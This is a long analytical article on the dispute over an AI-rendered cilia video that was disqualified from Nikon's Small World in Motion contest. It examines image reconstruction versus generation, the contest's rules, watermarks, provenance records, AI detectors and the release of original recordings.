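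A learned noise remover can therefore both reconstruct and generate. It reconstructs where the signal is strong, but the weaker the signal, the less the recording constrains the output. One way to find the boundary is to run several differently trained programs on the same recording. Any details they disagree on depend on the training. Agreement is less conclusive, since all the programs may have learned from similar images. It is better to test them on specimens with a known structure, like the line chart, as long as these resemble the specimens that matter. Good results on healthy cilia, for example, are weak evidence that a program will work on cilia affected by rare forms of PCD.

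None of this shows that Xu used such a program on the contest footage. He says he used AI after reconstruction, to distinguish and display features.

### AI colouring of marked-out structures

If AI marks out the cilia in a greyscale film and another program colours the marked pixels green, the result is a recording coloured according to the AI's interpretation. The AI may misplace a boundary or mislabel debris as a cilium, but the greyscale shapes remain, and a viewer who has both versions can spot the mistake.

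The purple structures that Edward Phelps noticed could flicker because of a threshold like the 16 in the earlier example. A faint shape that measured 15.8, 16.1 and 15.9 in successive frames would turn purple for only one frame. Colouring is a much weaker explanation for cilia ten times as long as the nuclei, because it can't lengthen a cilium, although it can join two that overlap or mark a small spot as a nucleus.

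Even if its user only asks for colour, an image generator that redraws the frame may also sharpen a blurred edge, complete a cilium that goes out of focus or give a vague patch the outline of a cell. Removing the colour from the result doesn't bring back the original greyscale image. The simplest check is to remove the colour, blur the result to match the microscope's resolution, and subtract the original frame. Recolouring alone should leave little more than differences in brightness, so the software drew any whole structures that remain.

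The phrase "distinguish and visualize features" could mean colouring what was already in the footage, which is image processing, or creating new imagery, which is generation. Xu's denial that AI generated the cilia or their motion suggests the first. But he also described the regions beneath the cilia as rendered, which makes it doubtful that colouring was all that happened.

### Cell bodies beneath real cilia

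The classification of those regions depends on what the greyscale sequence shows there. If cell bodies are recognisable, the rendering may have only coloured them. If the area is dark or blurred, the shapes of the rendered cells did not come from the sequence, and they are unconstrained content however realistic they look.

The published method gives some reason to expect the second case. At 279 images a second, Xu and colleagues could film an area of only about 13 by 13 micrometres. An airway cell and its cilia are roughly 26 micrometres tall, so a side view of the whole cell would need a frame about twice as high. A 13-micrometre frame would hold the cilia and, at most, the upper part of one or two cells. A film taken from above could fit the cell tops, but the nuclei would be out of focus.

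This doesn't establish how the contest video was made. The same system can cover 169 by 169 micrometres at lower speeds, enough for a row of about 24 cells, and the nearly motionless cilia of some PCD patients don't need a fast camera. Xu may also have used a different arrangement with the 100X objective. But with the published system, it would be difficult to capture a wide, continuous field of complete cells beneath sharp, fast-moving cilia in a single recording.

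Drawing the missing part is not wrong in itself. Scientific illustrators routinely combine measured and imagined elements, and readers can learn from both if they know which is which. The grey curve in Xu's paper is a small example. But when a film is presented as showing a patient's cells, viewers will compare the parts with each other. Critics judged the length of the cilia against the nuclei, and if the nuclei were drawn for effect, that comparison is not evidence about the child's airway. Xu would then have answered one of the strongest objections to the cilia, but only by conceding that a prominent part of the picture wasn't an observation.

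### The line between transforming and generating

The signatories of the open letter write that microscopists rely on AI for segmentation, improving the signal-to-noise ratio, and unmixing, which separates overlapping signals. They don't object to AI as such, but draw the limit "between transforming what was recorded and generating what was not". In her appeal for signatures, pleasantine adds reconstruction to the list of routine uses.

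Some accepted uses depend more on assumptions than others. Unmixing can be close to plain algebra. Suppose one detector receives 90% of the light from dye A and 20% of the light from dye B, and a second detector receives the rest. If the detectors read 11 and 9, then, ignoring noise, each dye must have contributed 10. Removing noise from a faint recording, by contrast, can depend heavily on the software's assumptions about what the image should look like.

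The main difficulty with the letter's distinction is that a program for learned reconstruction transforms a recording and adds detail the recording lacks in the same operation, so nobody can say where one ends and the other begins. The problem is older than AI, because conventional programs designed to produce smooth images also fill gaps. A strict ban on anything the microscope didn't record could rule out respected methods, while a looser rule might allow almost anything that began with a real file. pleasantine concedes that the boundary needs work and hopes the letter will start a discussion about where appropriate enhancement ends.

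The best reply is to apply the distinction to one detail at a time, asking whether each would stay the same if the software's assumptions changed. A cilium that appears in the greyscale sequence, and that several methods place in the same position, is part of what was recorded even if AI removed the noise around it, but a nucleus that changes size or disappears when someone runs the program again is not. Some details will fall in between, as the weak measurement of the two points did, and it is sensible to report their uncertainty.

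The reply works less well when nobody outside the laboratory has the recording, since viewers can't run any of these tests on a finished film. It also leaves judges to decide how much uncertainty is too much. But the vagueness of the boundary matters less in this case, because the dispute is over whether the cell bodies in Xu's video were invented to improve its look or merely coloured from a clear recording. Any reasonable reading of the boundary would rule out the first and allow the second.

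### What viewers need to know about the processing

Scientific journals generally expect authors to describe how they processed their images and to keep the original files. Readers need this because the finished image alone doesn't show which details came from y in the equation and which came from the assumptions.

Xu and colleagues describe their methods thoroughly in their paper. They list the corrections they made and give the width of the smoothing filter. They explain that they selected cilia with visible tips that stayed in focus for at least one full beat, so readers know the 20 cilia aren't a random sample. They identify which graph is a simulation. They also deposited representative raw sequences and their software in public archives so other researchers can repeat the reconstruction.

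Nikon's original page for the contest video had room for a caption, a technique and a magnification. The signatories of the open letter asked for much of what a methods section would contain, including what the sample was, what was labelled and how, and how the images were reconstructed. A contest entry doesn't need a full methods section, and few viewers would read one. The most useful addition for them would have been a short note. Based on Xu's account, it could have said that the microscope recorded the cilia, and that a later rendering step using AI produced the colours and the regions beneath the cilia. This would have warned viewers not to read the blue shapes as a child's cell nuclei.

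## What the rule said and how Nikon applied it

Nikon decided the case under a short rule in the Small World in Motion rules, which states that "AI generated videos are not permitted" and that the sponsor, Nikon Instruments, "holds the right to request the original video for verification". The rule doesn't mention colouring, rendering or reconstruction. Both the *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* and its signature form, *Sign the open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*, quote this text. Nikon Small World's separate official rules for the still-image contest contain the same sentence with "image" in place of "video".

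### What the wording leaves open

The still-image rules don't define "AI generated" or list the kinds of processing that Nikon accepts. They allow entrants to submit .psd files, Photoshop's working format, which suggests that editing is normal. On the entry form, entrants describe each image and give the make and model of their equipment. Nikon may request other information, but the rules don't require entrants to declare AI or any other processing.

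"Original" is also undefined. For a film shot with an ordinary camera on a microscope, the original is the camera's file. For a super-resolution video like Xu's, it could mean the raw recording or the greyscale sequence that software reconstructed from it. Nikon could check the AI rendering against either one, but it would need the raw recording to check the reconstruction.

The still-image rules mention AI once more, in a sentence that voids submissions "generated by AI, script, macro or other automated means". That sentence follows a limit of three images per person, so it is probably aimed mainly at people who use software to submit entries in bulk. It does little to clarify how much AI a single image may contain.

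### Nikon's powers over an entry

The still-image rules give Nikon wide powers. The video rules probably contain most of the same terms, because the two sets are worded almost identically wherever published passages overlap. HeySuccess, a website that lists competitions, reposted the video rules for the contest with an April 2024 deadline, and they include the disqualification clause. Nikon also uses matching language for the prizes in both contests.

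| Power | Still-image rules, 2026 | Video rules |
|---|---|---|
| Disqualify an entry at Nikon's "sole discretion" | Yes | Yes, in the 2024 edition |
| Make decisions that bind entrants and are final | Yes | Probably |
| Give a disqualified winner's prize to a runner-up | Yes, if Nikon chooses | Probably, and Nikon moved the other winners up in 2026 |
| Change the rules without notice | Yes | Probably |
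| Enforce a term after failing to enforce it earlier | Yes | Probably |

The disqualification clause lets Nikon remove an entry if it "believes" that the entry fails to meet the guidelines "in any way whatsoever". Nikon doesn't have to prove how someone made a video, or even show that its belief is the most likely explanation. So the ruling against Xu isn't evidence that Nikon had conclusive proof, although it may have.

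An entrant would have little to gain by challenging a decision. Under the still-image rules, disputes go to the courts of Suffolk County, New York, and a successful entrant can recover only out-of-pocket costs, not lawyers' fees. If the video rules have the same terms, a court will probably never decide what "AI generated" means in this contest.

### Nikon's two positions

Nikon first defended the entry, in the statement that Khedkar quotes, and later reached the opposite result.

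| | Initial response | Ruling of 9 October |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the AI use | Enhancement of microscope data, not generation "from scratch" | None |
| Basis that Nikon gave | The purpose for which Xu had used AI | The video, "supporting materials" and consultation with judges |
| Result | The use of AI complied | The video did not comply |

Before disqualifying the winner, Nikon Small World posted a notice on its home page that it was "reviewing the available information". The page still carried the headline about abnormal cilia in a child. Khedkar also reports that Nikon intended to review both the video and its AI policy before deciding.

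Nikon published no reasoning with the ruling, so any explanation of the change is an inference. Xu had given Nikon technical documentation by the time of the open letter, and the company may have learned from it that AI did more than it had first understood. Or Nikon may have learned little new but adopted a stricter reading of its rule. The plan to review the AI policy fits the second explanation, as does Nikon's later admission that the rules needed to be reviewed.

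Xu might also have failed to supply an original that supported the finished video. Nikon cited the rules on generative AI and didn't mention a failed verification, but the same sentence of the rules covers both, so its wording doesn't rule this out. Public criticism evidently contributed to the second review, but it didn't necessarily determine the result, since a company under pressure can still find a real breach.

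### From a part to the whole

Critics could make a simple argument for disqualification:

1. The rules bar AI-generated videos.
2. This video contains AI-generated parts.
3. Therefore, the rules bar this video.

The conclusion needs a further premise, that a video counts as AI-generated if AI generated some part of it. A word that fits part of a work doesn't always fit the whole, and whether it does depends on why the word is being used. An essay with one copied page is plagiarised, because a teacher who bans plagiarism wants every page to be the student's own. But a book with one ghostwritten paragraph isn't usually called ghostwritten, since a reader who asks whether a book is ghostwritten wants to know who wrote most of it.

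The second premise is also disputable, because the AI may only have coloured cell bodies already visible in the greyscale sequence.

The verdict therefore depends on both what the AI did and how much of a video the rule covers:

| A video is "AI generated" if... | AI only coloured recorded structures | AI drew cell bodies beneath recorded cilia | AI made the whole video |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI made all of it | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
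| AI made any visible structure in it | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| A generative model produced the final picture, even just to add colour | Barred if a generative model did the colouring | Barred | Barred |

Nikon's ruling fits every cell marked "barred." Nikon must have rejected Xu's denial that AI generated the video, or moved from its view that the rule covered only videos made entirely by AI to one of the broader readings.

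The middle row seems the most likely basis for the decision, because it explains the ruling without assuming that Nikon secretly concluded the whole video was synthetic or that it banned a way of adding false colour. Nikon may not have completely changed its mind. "From scratch" can describe a whole video or just a cell body that AI drew where the microscope had recorded nothing, so Nikon might have kept that phrase as its test and applied it to each part of the picture. This is a guess, since the decision is unpublished.

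### The case for a narrow reading

The plain wording favours Xu. Nikon barred "AI generated videos", and most people wouldn't use that phrase for a real recording with some AI additions. Nikon could easily have worded the rule to bar videos that contain AI-generated elements.

A broad ban could also cover tools that microscopists use every day. Nikon promotes AI methods for recovering contrast, improving the signal-to-noise ratio and segmentation, so it would be odd for the company to disqualify videos for using them. This argument supports allowing image enhancement much more strongly than it supports allowing AI to draw new cell bodies.

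Fairness is also some reason to read the ambiguity in entrants' favor. They had only the text to guide them, and Nikon, which wrote it, could have prevented the ambiguity more easily than any entrant. Courts sometimes apply the same idea to contracts and resolve an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it, usually after other ways of finding its meaning have failed.

Nikon's initial statement is good evidence that Xu's reading of the rule was reasonable, although he can't have relied on it when he entered, because entries closed on 30 April and the statement came after the award. If the company that wrote the rule could conclude that the use of AI complied, even after seeing the finished video and the public controversy, an entrant could honestly conclude the same. TechSpot reports that Xu still maintained he had broken no rule.

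The clause about late enforcement only partly answers this objection. It lets Nikon enforce a term it previously failed to enforce, but in Xu's case Nikon had also publicly stated that he complied.

### The case for a broad reading

The broad reading fits the purpose of the contest better. Nikon describes Small World as a competition for images "taken through the microscope", and puts the phrase in capitals. The still-image rules require entrants to take their images with a light microscope and use a microscope objective "in all work". A cell body drawn entirely by AI meets neither requirement, even if the cilia above it are real.

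Nikon's right to request the original also supports a broader reading of the rule. Under the narrowest reading, the original would only have to show that some recording existed. Nikon would have no reason to compare it closely with the entry, because invented structures would be allowed. Checking the original is much more useful if it is supposed to support what viewers see.

The narrow reading, under which the rule bans only wholly AI-generated videos, would also let someone film one real cell for a second, use an image generator to surround it with a thousand others, and enter the result as a microscope video. Few entrants or judges would accept that outcome.

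A broad reading of the rule still needs a limit, or an entrant could lose the prize for removing a little noise. The most sensible limit is to disqualify a video only if AI added visible structures that the recording doesn't support, which would still allow recolouring and well-supported reconstruction.

On balance, the broad reading with that limit is the better interpretation of the contest's rules, though the sentence about AI didn't make it clear to entrants. Unclear wording is a stronger objection to punishing someone than to withdrawing a prize. If a video doesn't qualify, leaving it in first place is unfair to entrants whose videos do, even if its maker misunderstood the rule in good faith. The unclear wording also makes Nikon's silence about its reasons harder to defend, because Xu and future entrants need to know which use of AI broke the rule.

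### Nikon's other film contest

Nikon Corporation had already addressed AI editing more clearly in a different competition, the 2024–25 Nikon Film and Photo Contest. The *Short Film Competition Entry Guideline* prohibits videos and images "generated by AI" but expressly allows entrants to use AI to edit footage they shot. The contest's *FAQ* repeats this distinction in answer to whether people may submit work made with AI.

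Nikon Corporation's wording is weak evidence for either side of what Nikon Instruments meant, because the Small World still-image rules state that the contest isn't associated with other Nikon companies. Xu's defenders could argue that Nikon's own usage separates generating a video from editing one. His critics could reply that Nikon Corporation wrote an exception for editing and Nikon Instruments did not.

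The film contest also has a different purpose. Its theme was "Inspire", and it accepted short films shot with any equipment. An invented background may be acceptable in a film that viewers take as art, but it may mislead them if they think they are seeing an observation of a patient's cells.

Even the clearer rule wouldn't fully resolve Xu's case. Adding colour to his own footage would count as editing. Drawing missing cell bodies might count as either editing or generation, and many editing programs can now fill in part of a picture with generated content. The exception for editing allows entrants to use AI but doesn't specify how much new material they may add.

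Under the film guideline, Nikon Corporation can cancel an award and demand the prize back if it finds a breach. The Small World still-image rules let Nikon Instruments disqualify people who break them, and a "potential winner" who doesn't comply forfeits the prize. But the rules don't expressly require a winner to return money already paid.

### Ineligible, inaccurate or dishonest

Nikon found that the video was ineligible, but not that the picture was inaccurate or that Xu was dishonest. Each of those findings would need different evidence.

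Nikon had to compare the entry with its rules to judge whether it was eligible. Someone judging its accuracy would have to compare the video with the recordings behind it and with what specialists know about airway cells. An AI animation could show PCD correctly and still be ineligible. A genuine recording of healthy cilia would mislead viewers if its caption attributed it to a patient, even if it met the rule on AI.

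Whether Xu was dishonest depends on what he knew and what he told Nikon. Khedkar describes researchers' frustration with "undisclosed" AI use, and the original public caption disclosed none. But Nikon wrote and published that page, so the missing disclosure doesn't show what Xu wrote on his entry form or told Nikon when it contacted him as a winner. Even an inaccurate answer could be an honest mistake if he understood "AI generated" to mean a video that wasn't based on a real recording.

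Nikon worded its finding as a statement about the video, but TechSpot wrote that an investigation had found "that Xu had violated the competition's rules". Readers may take TechSpot's wording as an accusation of misconduct.

### Rules and checks since the ruling

Nikon gave no date for revisiting its rules. The still-image results, which the rules had scheduled for around 15 October, soon followed. CP24's *Astonishing winning images from Nikon's Small World photography competition 2026* (2026), a CNN report, covered the results on 21 October.

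Ole Bielfeldt of Germany won Nikon's 2026 photomicrography competition with a picture of ink droplets inside a printer. Nikon Small World's *2026 Photomicrography Competition* (2026) lists a jumping spider with pollen second and neurons in an expanded mouse brain third. Slashdot's *Ink Droplets In Motion Snag Top Prize In Nikon Small World Contest* (2026) quotes an Ars Technica report that Bielfeldt beat 1,802 other entries from 69 countries and doesn't use AI in his images. He rebuilt the printer so that the paper moved instead of the printhead, then used a flash in a dark room to freeze the droplets' motion.

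Bielfeldt's win isn't evidence that Nikon had introduced stricter checks. Under the contest's timetable, Nikon would have notified potential winners around 1 August, almost seven weeks before public doubts about Xu's video began. It could still have examined their original files again before the announcement. In the comment Slashdot quotes, Nikon spokesperson Eric Flem praised the ingenuity and artistry of Bielfeldt's picture and didn't mention verification.

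The 2027 contest is Nikon's first chance to give entrants a clearer rule before they submit. Nikon issued the 2025 call for entries on 25 March, about five weeks before the deadline (Nikon, 2025), so a similar schedule would put the 2027 call in the spring. Nikon could publish new wording earlier, and the still-image rules allow it to do so without an announcement.

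## What could prove where the video came from

Nikon could disqualify the video without publishing any evidence, and its ruling did not settle whether the footage of the cilia came from a microscope. A watermark, a signed record of the file's history, an automatic AI detector or the original recording could each help answer that. Public debate has centred on watermarks, mainly because outsiders could check the published video for one.

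### The watermark claim

Ian Donovan, an MD/PhD student at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Texas, said the video carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google DeepMind developed for AI-generated content. *Contest-Winning Microscope Video Is Full of AI Confabulations, Scientists Say* (McKay, 2026) credits the claim to CNN. According to PetaPixel, as quoted by Slashdot, Donovan ran the video through Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which reported a SynthID mark.

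Press accounts disagree about which file had the mark. PetaPixel and McKay place it in the video, TechSpot in the "source image", and Monitor's *Prva nagrada odvzeta zaradi goljufanja z umetno inteligenco* (2026), a Slovenian report, in the source files. TechSpot and Monitor probably mean the published video or a still from it. According to *Sign the open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion*, no outsider had been able to examine the raw recording, so Donovan is unlikely to have had the files behind the video.

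A mark in the greyscale sequence would be very damaging to Xu, because that footage is supposed to predate the AI rendering, but one in the finished video would be much less surprising, since Xu acknowledges using AI on it. If Donovan tested a copy from a website or social media, someone else could have added the mark while preparing the clip. Nothing in these reports suggests this happened, but only a test of the file Xu submitted would rule it out.

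Gemini's exact reply also matters, because an AI assistant can check for a watermark or assess whether a video looks artificial, and the second is much weaker evidence. None of these reports quotes the reply or describes a second check. McKay (2026), in *Contest-Winning Microscope Video Thrown Out for Using Generative AI*, later stated the watermark as fact, also without describing a check. The claim is credible, since anyone with the same file could repeat the test and expose a mistake, but in these accounts it rests on one person's result.

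Neither Xu nor Nikon addresses the watermark in the statements quoted in these reports, including Nikon's ruling. Xu wrote about the AI step in general, saying that it served to "distinguish and color structures with similar morphology". PetaPixel could no longer find his LinkedIn comments on 1 October, so any reply he made there about the watermark might have disappeared too.

### How hidden watermarks work

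A visible watermark is a logo or label on the picture, which anyone can read. A hidden watermark changes pixels by amounts too small to see, but a detector can pick up the changes by adding many of them together.

Suppose an AI tool marks a picture by making half the pixels one brightness level lighter and the other half one level darker, following a secret pattern. A detector that has a copy of the pattern adds up the brightness of the pixels the pattern lightens and subtracts the brightness of those it darkens. In an unmarked picture, the result is usually close to zero because the pattern has nothing to do with the scene. In a marked picture of 10,000 pixels, each pixel adds one level, so the result is about 10,000.

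Chance variation makes the test imperfect. If brightness varies independently from pixel to pixel with a standard deviation of 20 levels, the total has a standard deviation of 20 × √10,000, or 2,000. A typical marked picture therefore scores five standard deviations above zero, and the designer has to decide how high a score counts as a detection:

| Score needed for a detection | Unmarked pictures flagged by mistake | Marked pictures missed |
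|---|---|---|
| 6,000 (3 standard deviations) | 0.13% | 2.3% |
| 8,000 (4 standard deviations) | 0.003% | 16% |

SynthID uses trained neural networks instead of a fixed pattern like this one, but its designers face the same trade-off. The percentages in the example aren't SynthID's error rates. Judging how much weight Donovan's result deserves would require the error rates of Google's detector on heavily processed microscope footage, which may differ from those on holiday photos.

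Some evidence suggests that the mark survives ordinary use. TNW's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes how the fact-checking site Snopes used it in 2026 to expose a fake picture of US senator Mitch McConnell in a hospital bed. The mark was still readable after people took screenshots of the picture and shared them on Reddit and X. This is a single success, so it doesn't show how often the mark can be detected.

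A missing mark proves little, because marks can be lost and many AI tools never add one. As TNW points out, SynthID works only if the tool's maker takes part, and many open-source models and some large AI companies don't use it. So if Gemini had found no mark in Xu's video, that wouldn't have cleared him.

OpenAI began adding SynthID to its images in May 2026, after the contest closed to entries on 30 April. If the SynthID mark was already in the file Xu submitted, it more likely came from a tool made by Google or by another company that had adopted SynthID earlier.

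### What a watermark says about the two accounts

A SynthID mark can appear on a picture that AI made entirely or on a real one that somebody edited with AI. This ambiguity arose in a photo contest run by the lens maker Tokina. PetaPixel's *Tokina Pulls Photo Contest Winner After Reddit Claims it Was AI-Generated* (2026) explains that the mark on the winning picture meant either that Google's image generator had made all of it or that one of Google's editing tools had significantly altered it. The photographer had also posted a video that appeared to show the same scene. In *The Week Photography Contests Lost the Plot*, alexkess adds that a phone's built-in processing can trigger a SynthID mark.

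Suppose there are 100 disputed microscope videos. The detector finds the mark in 90% of the videos that an AI tool edited or generated, and wrongly reports a mark in 1% of the rest.

| How the video was made | Videos | Videos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AI tool | 40 | 0.4 |
| Real footage edited with the tool | 30 | 27 |
| Generated entirely by the tool | 30 | 27 |

Before the check, there was a 60% chance that any one of these videos had involved the tool. For a flagged video the chance is 54 out of 54.4, or more than 99%, so the mark is excellent evidence that someone used the tool. But real and generated footage are equally common among the flagged videos, just as they were before the check, so the mark is no evidence about whether a microscope recorded the cilia.

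If edited videos kept a readable mark less often than generated ones, the detector would miss more of them. With detection rates of 80% for edited videos and 95% for generated ones, it would flag an average of 24 edited videos and 28.5 generated ones. The generated share of flagged videos that involved the tool would rise from 50% to 54%.

A bigger shift is possible if people with real footage tend to use other software. The description of Xu's method that Nikon added to its website, which McKay quotes, attributes the AI step to an "unsupervised neural-network method". Such a program learns to group similar features without examples that a person has labelled. A laboratory's own program of this kind wouldn't normally add SynthID. Suppose 20 of the 30 people who edited real footage had used one. The detector would then flag only about 9 edited videos and 27 generated ones, so a flagged video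 would be three times as likely to be generated as edited.

The figure of 20 is a guess and could be far off. The people who generated videos might also have chosen tools that leave no mark, which would restore the balance. Nikon wrote that the network was "part of" the process, so Xu could have used it alongside a commercial AI tool. If the mark is genuine and was in the submitted file, Nikon's description probably leaves something out. The mark would then be a reason to ask Xu which tools he used, but a much weaker reason to reject his statement that the cilia are real.

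According to McKay, Andrew Moore, a former judge of the contest, told the *Telegraph* that the video reminded him of "old photographs restored with AI". Even a portrait of a real person may, once restored with AI, carry the tool's watermark and show a face that the sitter wouldn't recognise.

### Signed provenance records

A signed provenance record can hold much more detail than a watermark about how a file was made. The main standard for these records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies.

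A camera that supports the standard computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on every bit of the picture. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash. The camera stores the hash in a record with details such as the device and the time, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key and recompute the hash to see whether the picture has changed. If the photographer later edits the picture in a program that also supports C2PA, the program adds another signed record that lists the edits and refers to the earlier one.

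A complete set of records for Xu's video would run from the camera through the reconstruction software to the AI rendering. It could show whether his account or his critics' is right, because a video generated from a written description would have no capture record.

A valid signature shows that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it, but not what was under the microscope. A signed film of healthy cilia with a false caption would pass every check. The record's list of edits may also be vague. For example, "applied AI filter" would leave open whether the filter coloured a cell or generated one. Records can be lost as a file circulates, so their absence isn't suspicious.

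The bigger problem in microscopy is that few people would have such records to show. PhotoWorkout's *AI Made the Hasselblad Masters 2026 Shortlist* (2026) lists support in some Canon, Sony and Leica cameras, all made for photographers, and notes that adoption is voluntary. Xu's published method uses the team's own software to compute each image from 25 exposures, so the team would have had to build signing into that software as well.

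A hash would be an easy substitute. Nikon could ask entrants to compute a hash of the original recording and submit it on the entry form, without sending the recording itself. If a dispute arose, the entrant would hand over the file and Nikon would check it against the hash. A match would show that the file existed by the contest deadline and wasn't made or altered later to answer critics, but not that it was genuine.

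### Automatic AI detectors

Developers train AI detectors on large sets of real and generated images so that the detectors can score how likely a new image is to be artificial. Unlike a watermark check, this method doesn't require cooperation from the company that made the AI tool.

McKay writes that most detectors "fare poorly". PhotoWorkout estimates that they catch about 70 to 85% of current AI images and expects that share to fall as generators improve, but the figure does not come from a test. Even with an accurate catch rate, a contest organiser would also need to know how often a detector flags real images, because one that flagged every picture would catch all the fakes.

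False alarms are especially important in a contest where most entries are real. If 5 of the 347 entries to the 2026 contest were AI-generated, a detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the other 342 would flag 4 generated videos and about 17 real ones. A flagged video would have only a 19% chance of being generated, and the detector would still miss one generated video.

The false alarm rate could easily be higher than 5% for microscope videos. The training data for a detector built mostly on everyday photographs includes few images of glowing green cilia on a black background, and false colour and noise removal may give real footage the smoothness that the detector treats as a sign of AI. Training a detector on microscope images would help. It would still be of little use for Xu's video, where the dispute is over real footage that AI altered, unless it could score each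 part of the picture separately. Detectors are useful for choosing which entries to examine more closely, but a high score alone is a poor reason to take away a prize.

### What the original recording would settle

Comparing the finished video with the greyscale sequence would test Xu's account directly, because if it is true, each cilium should appear in both. In the example of 30 edited and 30 generated videos, suppose the cilia match an original in 95% of the edited videos and 2% of the generated ones. A match would then make real footage about 48 times as likely as generation, while a mismatch would make generation about 20 times as likely as real footage. These percentages are also invented, but any plausible ones would make the comparison more informative than the watermark.

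The 2% allows for the possibility that the original is fake. A greyscale sequence is a processed video, and outsiders would have to trust that it came from a microscope. The raw recording is stronger evidence because other researchers can rerun the reconstruction and check whether it produces the same greyscale sequence. With a method like the one Xu has published, each image would be reconstructed from 25 exposures, each with its own noise and a slightly different pattern of light. Faking all of those exposures consistently would be much harder than faking one convincing greyscale film.

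The comparison could also give a mixed result. If the cilia matched but the greyscale sequence was dark where the finished video shows cell bodies, Xu would be right that AI didn't generate the cilia, and Nikon would still have had good grounds to disqualify the video.

Only the laboratory's records could establish that the cells came from a child with PCD and connect the sample to the file. Even a genuine raw recording couldn't prove the diagnosis, because cilia from a healthy person can also beat abnormally after an infection or drug treatment.

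Melanie White, the Queensland cell biologist, told *Nature* that researchers must be able to rely on an image being "grounded in the underlying measurement", McKay reports. Of the four kinds of evidence, only the original recording contains that measurement.

### What a useful release would contain

A greyscale film with no other information would leave many questions open. The signatories of *Open letter to Nikon Small World in Motion* asked for most of the following details along with it:

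| Information | What it would let others check |
|---|---|
| Recorded frame rate and playback speed | How fast the cilia really beat |
| Scale, as the width of a pixel in micrometres | Whether cilia and cells have normal sizes |
| Sample, including any drug treatment | Whether the cells came from a patient or a culture, and why they beat abnormally |
| Labels | Whether the team used dyes, and what each colour stands for |
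| Reconstruction steps | Whether the greyscale sequence follows from the raw recording |
| AI tools, with versions, settings and any written instructions | Whether the AI coloured shapes or drew them, and where a watermark could have come from |

Without the frame rate and playback speed, even a specialist could mistake healthy cilia for diseased ones just because the clip plays slowly.

In an update quoted by McKay, Nikon said it had received "detailed technical documentation" of the equipment, imaging methods and processing. But the company didn't specify whether the "supporting materials" mentioned in its later ruling included the original footage. On 8 October, pleasantine wrote that the recording was still unavailable for scrutiny, and Nikon published no technical material with its decision the next day. TechSpot reported on 12 October that some scientists thought Xu could have removed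 the doubts by sharing the greyscale video.

Releasing the greyscale sequence would still be useful, even though the prize has gone to someone else. Nikon ruled only on eligibility, so there has been no public finding on whether the cilia are real. If they are, the sequence is the best evidence Xu could offer.

### The cost of checking originals

Checking every original would be a lot of work for a contest of this size. If it took two hours to obtain a file, open it and compare it with the entry, checking all 347 entries would take 694 hours, or about 17 weeks of full-time work for one person. In the still-image contest, the winner competed against 1,802 other entries, according to Slashdot. Checking that contest at the same rate would take about 90 weeks.

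Nikon could check only the videos it plans to honour. In 2026 there were 31 of these, 5 winners and 26 honourable mentions.

| What Nikon checks in the video contest | Hours |
|---|---|
| All 347 entries, 2 hours each | 694 |
| The 31 finalists, 2 hours each | 62 |
| The top five for 8 hours each and the honourable mentions for 2 | 92 |

The third option seems the most sensible. It allows a full day for a complicated entry such as Xu's, including time to consult a specialist. The judges met in early June and Nikon announced the result in mid-September, so one person could comfortably do the work in that time. File size isn't a serious obstacle either. A ten-second clip at 30 frames a second has 300 frames, which would require 7,500 exposures at 25 per frame. If each exposure were 256 by 256 pixels, with two bytes per pixel, the raw recording would take up about one gigabyte.

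Checking only finalists lets a generated video compete until late in the process, and the video may push a real one off the shortlist. Nikon could deal with this by having the judges rank a few reserves. A generated video that wins nothing and never appears in the gallery does little harm, so there is little to gain from finding it.

The check has to involve a real comparison, though. Nikon's LinkedIn update, quoted in Slashdot's account of the accusations, refers to information from an "initial vetting", so the company had looked into Xu's entry in some way before the award. Nikon still presented the video as a medical observation. Two hours spent collecting documents would probably not have helped, but a cilia specialist with the greyscale sequence might have found the problem in minutes.

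### Patient privacy and unpublished methods

A laboratory may hesitate to release a patient's recording, especially a child's. The images are unlikely to identify anyone, since they show only a few cells, but file names and laboratory notes can contain a name or hospital number. Because PCD is rare, the gene involved, the patient's age and the hospital may also be enough for someone to recognise the family.

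This is a good reason to limit what the laboratory releases, but a weak reason to release nothing. The coloured video is already public, and the same few seconds in greyscale would reveal little more about the child. The laboratory could give the diagnosis without the exact age, hospital or other personal details. Consent is a harder problem, because a family that agreed to a prize video may not have agreed to public release of the raw data. The laboratory might have to ask again or consult its ethics committee. In the meantime, an independent specialist could examine the files in confidence.

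Researchers also have reason to protect unpublished methods, because a rival could copy them or disclosure could spoil a patent application. This concern is stronger than usual here, since Nikon sells microscopes and an entrant might not want to give it the design of a new one. But a reviewer could compare two videos by matching the cilia frame by frame, without knowing the microscope's design. Checking the reconstruction would require more disclosure, but an outside expert bound by a confidentiality agreement could do the check instead of Nikon's staff. Xu's team has already published the optics and software of a closely related system, which reduces how much could still be secret.

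Confidential review leaves the public relying on someone else's word. The open letter objects to Nikon's re-review for this reason, arguing that a process "conducted out of sight does not repair a public record". A reasonable compromise would be to give the reviewer everything and publish the reviewer's name and findings, along with a few seconds of greyscale footage beside the finished video. Entrants who can't accept that could publish their work elsewhere, but Nikon would have no good way to assure viewers that a microscope had recorded it.

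## Patients, entrants and the open letter to Nikon

By the time critics began asking for the original recording, people in many countries had watched the video believing it showed a sick child's airway. The open letter's signatories were at least as worried about those viewers as about the prize.

### How the video spread

Coverage by Finlay and Reck for CNN and in the *New York Times* helped to spread the video, as did Nikon's own channels. Nikon promoted Xu on its home page in the news headline and in a series of profiles called "Masters of Microscopy".

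The art and culture site Colossal covered the contest on 22 September, four days after specialists had made their doubts public. Andres called the video a "marvelous sight", repeated the caption about a child with PCD and didn't mention the dispute. The omission is understandable, since much of the criticism was on LinkedIn and Nikon still supported the entry.

Reports that questioned the footage also accepted its medical description. TechRadar, writing about the AI allegations on 1 October, said the footage showed cells moving "in a child's body", although clinics normally film cilia after brushing the cells out. TechSpot wrote on 12 October, three days after the disqualification, that Xu's video had "captured tiny cilia beating in the airways of a child". Nobody outside Nikon and Xu's team had been able to check whether the sample came from a patient.

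It is unclear whether CNN, the *New York Times* or Colossal corrected their first stories. CNN did return to the subject, since McKay credits it with reporting the watermark claim, but people who read only the first stories may still believe they saw a child's cilia.

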